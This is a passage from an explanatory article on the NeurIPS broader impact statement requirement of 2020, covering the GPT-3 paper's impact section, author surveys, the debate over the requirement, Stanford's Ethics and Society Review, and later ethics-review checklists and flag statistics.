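- **Misuse.** They listed uses such as disinformation, phishing and fraudulent essays. They had monitored online forums where people discussed such things and found no successful use of language models there, and they had asked professional analysts about state-backed groups. They judged the threat not to be immediate, but thought that more reliable models could change this.
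- **Bias.** They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow. For 83% of the 388 occupations they tried, it was a male one. They also tested which words the model associated with different races and religions, and found, for example, that it linked Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions.
- **Energy.** Training took a great deal of computing power, but they estimated that the finished model could write a hundred pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

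Much of this was original research, and few teams could have matched it. The paper had 31 authors, and some of them contributed mainly to the ethical analysis.

Reviewers liked the result. In the reviews that NeurIPS published for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), one reviewer thought the section could have made a great NeurIPS paper in itself. Another wanted more of it in the main body, even if some experimental results had to move to an appendix. The exemption from the page limit gave the authors room for a thorough discussion, but it also put that discussion after the part that everyone reads. A third reviewer praised the analysis of bias but admitted to not being an expert on the subject. Most technical reviewers were probably in the same position when judging whether a statement was adequate. In a summary that NeurIPS also published, the area chair noted that a large language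 model could attract malicious actors but concluded that the authors had addressed this thoroughly.

### How authors went about it

Abuhamad and Rheault ran an online survey about the new rule, and the vast majority of respondents who had submitted a paper said they spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Almost half found it easy, though some who worked on theory said they could only speculate. One respondent remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them think about where their research might lead.

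More than 75% of submitters believed that the statements played no part in decisions on papers. This was not quite true, since reviewers had to assess each statement and a few authors had to rewrite theirs to be accepted. For nearly everyone else, though, the statement had little or no effect on the decision, and people who expect that have little reason to spend a day writing one. Almost 90% of submitters also said it was unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate.

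These percentages come from very few people. Abuhamad and Rheault advertised the survey through mailing lists, Slack groups and social media, and got 50 responses, only about 37 of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. "More than 75%" therefore means roughly 28 people. Even if the 37 had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Respondents also chose to take part, and researchers with strong feelings about the rule may have been the most likely to do so.

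The sample was small, but 92% of respondents said examples of broader impact statements would have helped them most, a large enough majority to be informative. The one example NeurIPS recommended in its answers to authors' questions had a 191-word ethics section, not much longer than the average statement authors went on to write.

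## Did the NeurIPS requirement work, and why was it replaced?

NeurIPS dropped the separate broader impact statement after one year, before anyone could know much about its effects. The organisers had also never explained precisely what it was for, as Prunkl and colleagues complained. Such a requirement could make authors reflect on their work, give readers useful information, or change what research people do. Most of the evidence is about reflection, and very little is about changes to research.

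### The case for the statements

Prunkl and colleagues described four possible benefits of the requirement: anticipation, action, reflection and coordination. Authors know the technical limits of their methods, so they may anticipate a harmful use before anyone else does, which would give regulators more time to respond. Others can then act on the harm. Researchers can look for a technical remedy, legislators can write rules, and the public can pressure companies. Reflection might have a slower effect, by producing a generation of researchers who think about consequences when they choose their projects. And if thousands of authors write about risks, policymakers can see where the field agrees and disagrees.

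The requirement prompted some reflection. Most authors wrote something and some said they valued the exercise, though few spent long on it. The statements varied too much to show clearly what the field agreed on, but researchers could use them to study which harms authors noticed or overlooked.

Removing the separate section may have made ethics reviewers' work harder. In 2021 they found it hard to judge whether authors had considered an ethical issue without reading the whole paper. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organisers conceded that designated sections make this easier.

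### Did anyone change their research?

There seems to be no study of whether the 2020 rule changed anyone's research. Such a study would have to estimate what authors would have done without the rule, and NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree. The closest evidence comes from another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews.

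Reviewers at ICLR can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers, confirmed 446 by hand, and compared each with the original to see what the authors had done about the reviewer's concern.

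In 217 cases (49%) the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%) they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%) they had changed the methods or procedures in question, for example by removing identifying details from data, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

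The 17% is not an estimate of what the NeurIPS rule achieved. It concerns flags, which are reviewers' complaints and could have different effects from authors' own assessments in broader impact statements. The figure also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it includes changes that authors would have made anyway.

Some flags were also mistaken. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main part of the conference, and that at least 103 of them had no apparent ethical problem. An author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. Still, a specific complaint should be harder to ignore than a general request for a paragraph on society, so the 2020 statements probably didn't change research more often than the ICLR flags did.

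### Objections to the statements

Few machine learning researchers have training in ethics or social science. Prunkl and colleagues compared asking these researchers about social consequences to asking an ethicist whether a method for making an algorithm fair is computationally feasible. Even specialists find it hard to foresee how people will use a general-purpose technique.

One reply is that authors can get help, as in the British nanoscience experiment, where the applicants who engaged most with the larger effects of their work had involved specialists from other disciplines. Authors can also write about what they do understand, such as the conditions under which their method fails. But a rule that relies on outside help would need to give authors much more support than NeurIPS did in 2020, when most wrote their statements without such help.

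An impact statement based on guesswork may also do harm. Readers may trust a method too much because its authors listed no serious risks, and authors have a reason to pick minor ones, especially if their employer sells the technology. Authors may also come to see ethics as a formality to complete after the research is done. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, dropped a separate "Pathways to Impact" section from its applications because it wanted researchers to deal with impact in the proposal itself.

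Prunkl and colleagues suggested better guidance, published standards, and prizes for good statements. They did not promise that these would be enough, and they thought NeurIPS should keep the rule only if its benefits turned out to outweigh its drawbacks.

The requirement was a small burden on most authors in 2020, largely because they put so little effort into their statements. A statement as thorough as the one in the GPT-3 paper requires original research, and improving the average statement would probably take more of an author's time just before a deadline. Prunkl and colleagues expected the burden to shrink as people gained experience, and noted that many would think the responsibility to reduce harm justifies it. That justification holds only if the statements do reduce harm, and there is little evidence either way.

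### The dispute over ideology

The ethics review drew the angriest objection. In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that it was alarming for NeurIPS to reject papers based on ethics reviews. He asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?"

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's bias contest the following year, replied that people like Domingos would not admit that they lacked skills in qualitative work. She added, "Ethical assessment can be generalizable and sustainable." The argument soon turned to other controversies, and Domingos's former department publicly criticised his language, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

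Domingos made a broader case in a magazine article, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), where he described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias". Twitter's cropping algorithm is a counterexample.

His question about safeguards was better, because NeurIPS had rejected four papers on ethical grounds without public criteria. The conference published ethics guidelines the next year, partly in response to requests for more structure and transparency (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, 2021).

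But public criteria did not make reviewers agree. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper in 2021, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue. This shows that their judgements were unreliable, but not that they were politically biased. University ethics boards also vary a great deal in how they judge the same kind of study. Still, the disagreement counts against Chowdhury's confidence that ethical assessment generalises, at least as NeurIPS practised it. The danger Domingos described was limited mainly because the conference rejected so few papers on ethical grounds.

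### Why the timing mattered

Even excellent statements would have come too late to affect most of the projects they described, because authors wrote them after finishing the research.

For a 2015 networking paper, for example, researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to find out which websites were accessible. After a long debate, the SIGCOMM conference committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. Rejecting it might have discouraged similar studies, but it could not have protected the people whose browsers the researchers had already used.

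University ethics boards act early enough, but under the US federal regulation on human subjects, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board can therefore protect the volunteers in a face recognition study without considering the people a government might later track with the technology.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The process, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe it in *ESR*, then has four steps:

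1. The funding programme chooses the proposals it would like to support on their merits.
2. At least two members of a faculty panel read each of these proposals, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective.
3. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
4. The programme makes the final decision and releases the money only after the review is complete.

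Researchers on one project wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the system might learn to concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain. The system did not exist yet, so the researchers could easily adjust their plans. They committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, testing them with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity.

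Some early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. The organisers then required applicants to say how they would reduce each risk and how doing so would affect the project's design.

The differences between these processes are easier to see side by side. The first four rows follow Prunkl and colleagues' comparison.

| Process | Research covered | Effects considered | Benefits or harms | Timing |
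|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | All but very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| University ethics boards | Human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Some computing conferences, such as SIGCOMM | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly benefits | Early |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Proposals to participating grant programmes | Broad | Mainly harms | Early |

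In its first year, the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. In a survey of researchers with small grants, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their projects, and all were willing to go through it again.

These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. The survey reached researchers from only 23 projects, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Respondents were judging their own behaviour, and a few had applied to the programme because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of how the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand. Researchers also may not keep the promises they make in grant proposals, although the panel planned to check each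 year.

By November 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. NeurIPS, by comparison, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 alone. A panel can talk with a few dozen research teams a year, but a conference would need a very large number of reviewers to do the same for every submission. The threat of losing a grant would also not affect companies that pay for their own research.

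Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2022, wrote that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind had cited the conference's process as an impetus for their own, which would be an important indirect success for NeurIPS. The conference may have encouraged Stanford's review, but it was not the only influence. Bernstein and colleagues say they took inspiration for it from a Microsoft programme dating from 2013, and they describe the NeurIPS requirement as worthwhile but too late in the research process.

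### The 2021 checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference replaced the separate section with a paper checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. From a survey of authors and a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference, they had concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*).

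Authors answered most questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and could add a short justification or point to the relevant part of the paper. A "no" was not a reason for rejection. Authors still had to consider potential negative effects on society, but could discuss them wherever they fitted best. NeurIPS told reviewers to reward rather than punish authors who were open about limitations and possible harms.

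For example, a researcher who had written a paper on generating realistic faces could answer "yes" and point to a paragraph on disinformation, or answer "no" and explain why the paper had none. Someone who had proved a theorem with no foreseeable application could choose "n/a".

The organisers also put the checklist into the paper template so that authors would notice it and think about these questions before the last minute. This was an improvement on a statement written on the day of the deadline, but most authors start writing after they have done much of the research.

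The new rule also gave authors less incentive to discuss impact, because the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for effects on society, but did not reserve it for them. An author could spend the whole page on another experiment, which would probably do more to impress a technical reviewer. The checklist remained outside the limit, so authors could answer its question about impact without using any of that space, but a proper discussion left less room for technical work.

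In 2024, NeurIPS still used a checklist of yes-or-no questions and also offered authors an assistant based on a language model. The assistant examined their answers and suggested improvements, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024). Reviewers had no access to it. Such a tool could help authors notice gaps in their papers, but it could also make a careless author's answers look thoughtful.

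### Ethics review after 2020

NeurIPS kept the ethics review after the change and expanded it. From 2021, ethics reviewers could comment on papers, but only the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. NeurIPS also began sending flagged papers to ethics reviewers even if the papers had weak technical reviews, so the later numbers are not comparable with the 13 papers of 2020.

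| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track only) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |

In 2021 the chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes in time. They rejected another, from the separate datasets and benchmarks track, partly for ethical reasons. Eight more papers were accepted conditionally, and all of them eventually got in. Their authors had a strong reason to make changes because publication depended on it, unlike the ICLR authors whose papers had already failed.

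The weakest part of the process was deciding which papers to examine. Of the papers flagged in 2021, 97% were flagged by just one of their reviewers. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. The chairs later searched submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

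This makes the trend in the table hard to interpret. The 2023 chairs saw the falling flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They were particularly pleased that the rate in the datasets track had dropped from 25% to 11% (NeurIPS, 2023). But the overall rate then rose to its highest level yet in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024). The datasets track had grown, but at 2023's flag rates that growth would have raised the overall rate to only about 4%. Researchers may have become less careful, or reviewers may have become readier to tick the box, and the flag rate alone doesn't show which.

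NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers by 2025, according to its fact sheet for that year. Its call for the 2026 conference describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive (NeurIPS, 2026). The program committee can still reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's 2023 Code of Ethics, but it rarely does. When it has, the authors have received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit the paper.

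Other conferences have adopted similar measures. ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning have introduced some mix of impact or ethics statements, checklists and flags, and the computer vision conference CVPR has set ethical expectations for authors. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. In language processing, ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four received a recommendation to reject.

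These conferences do not automatically share ethical concerns with one another, so authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and hope the next reviewers miss the problem. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the concern. They also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission early in a project, while authors can still change what data they collect and which experiments they run.
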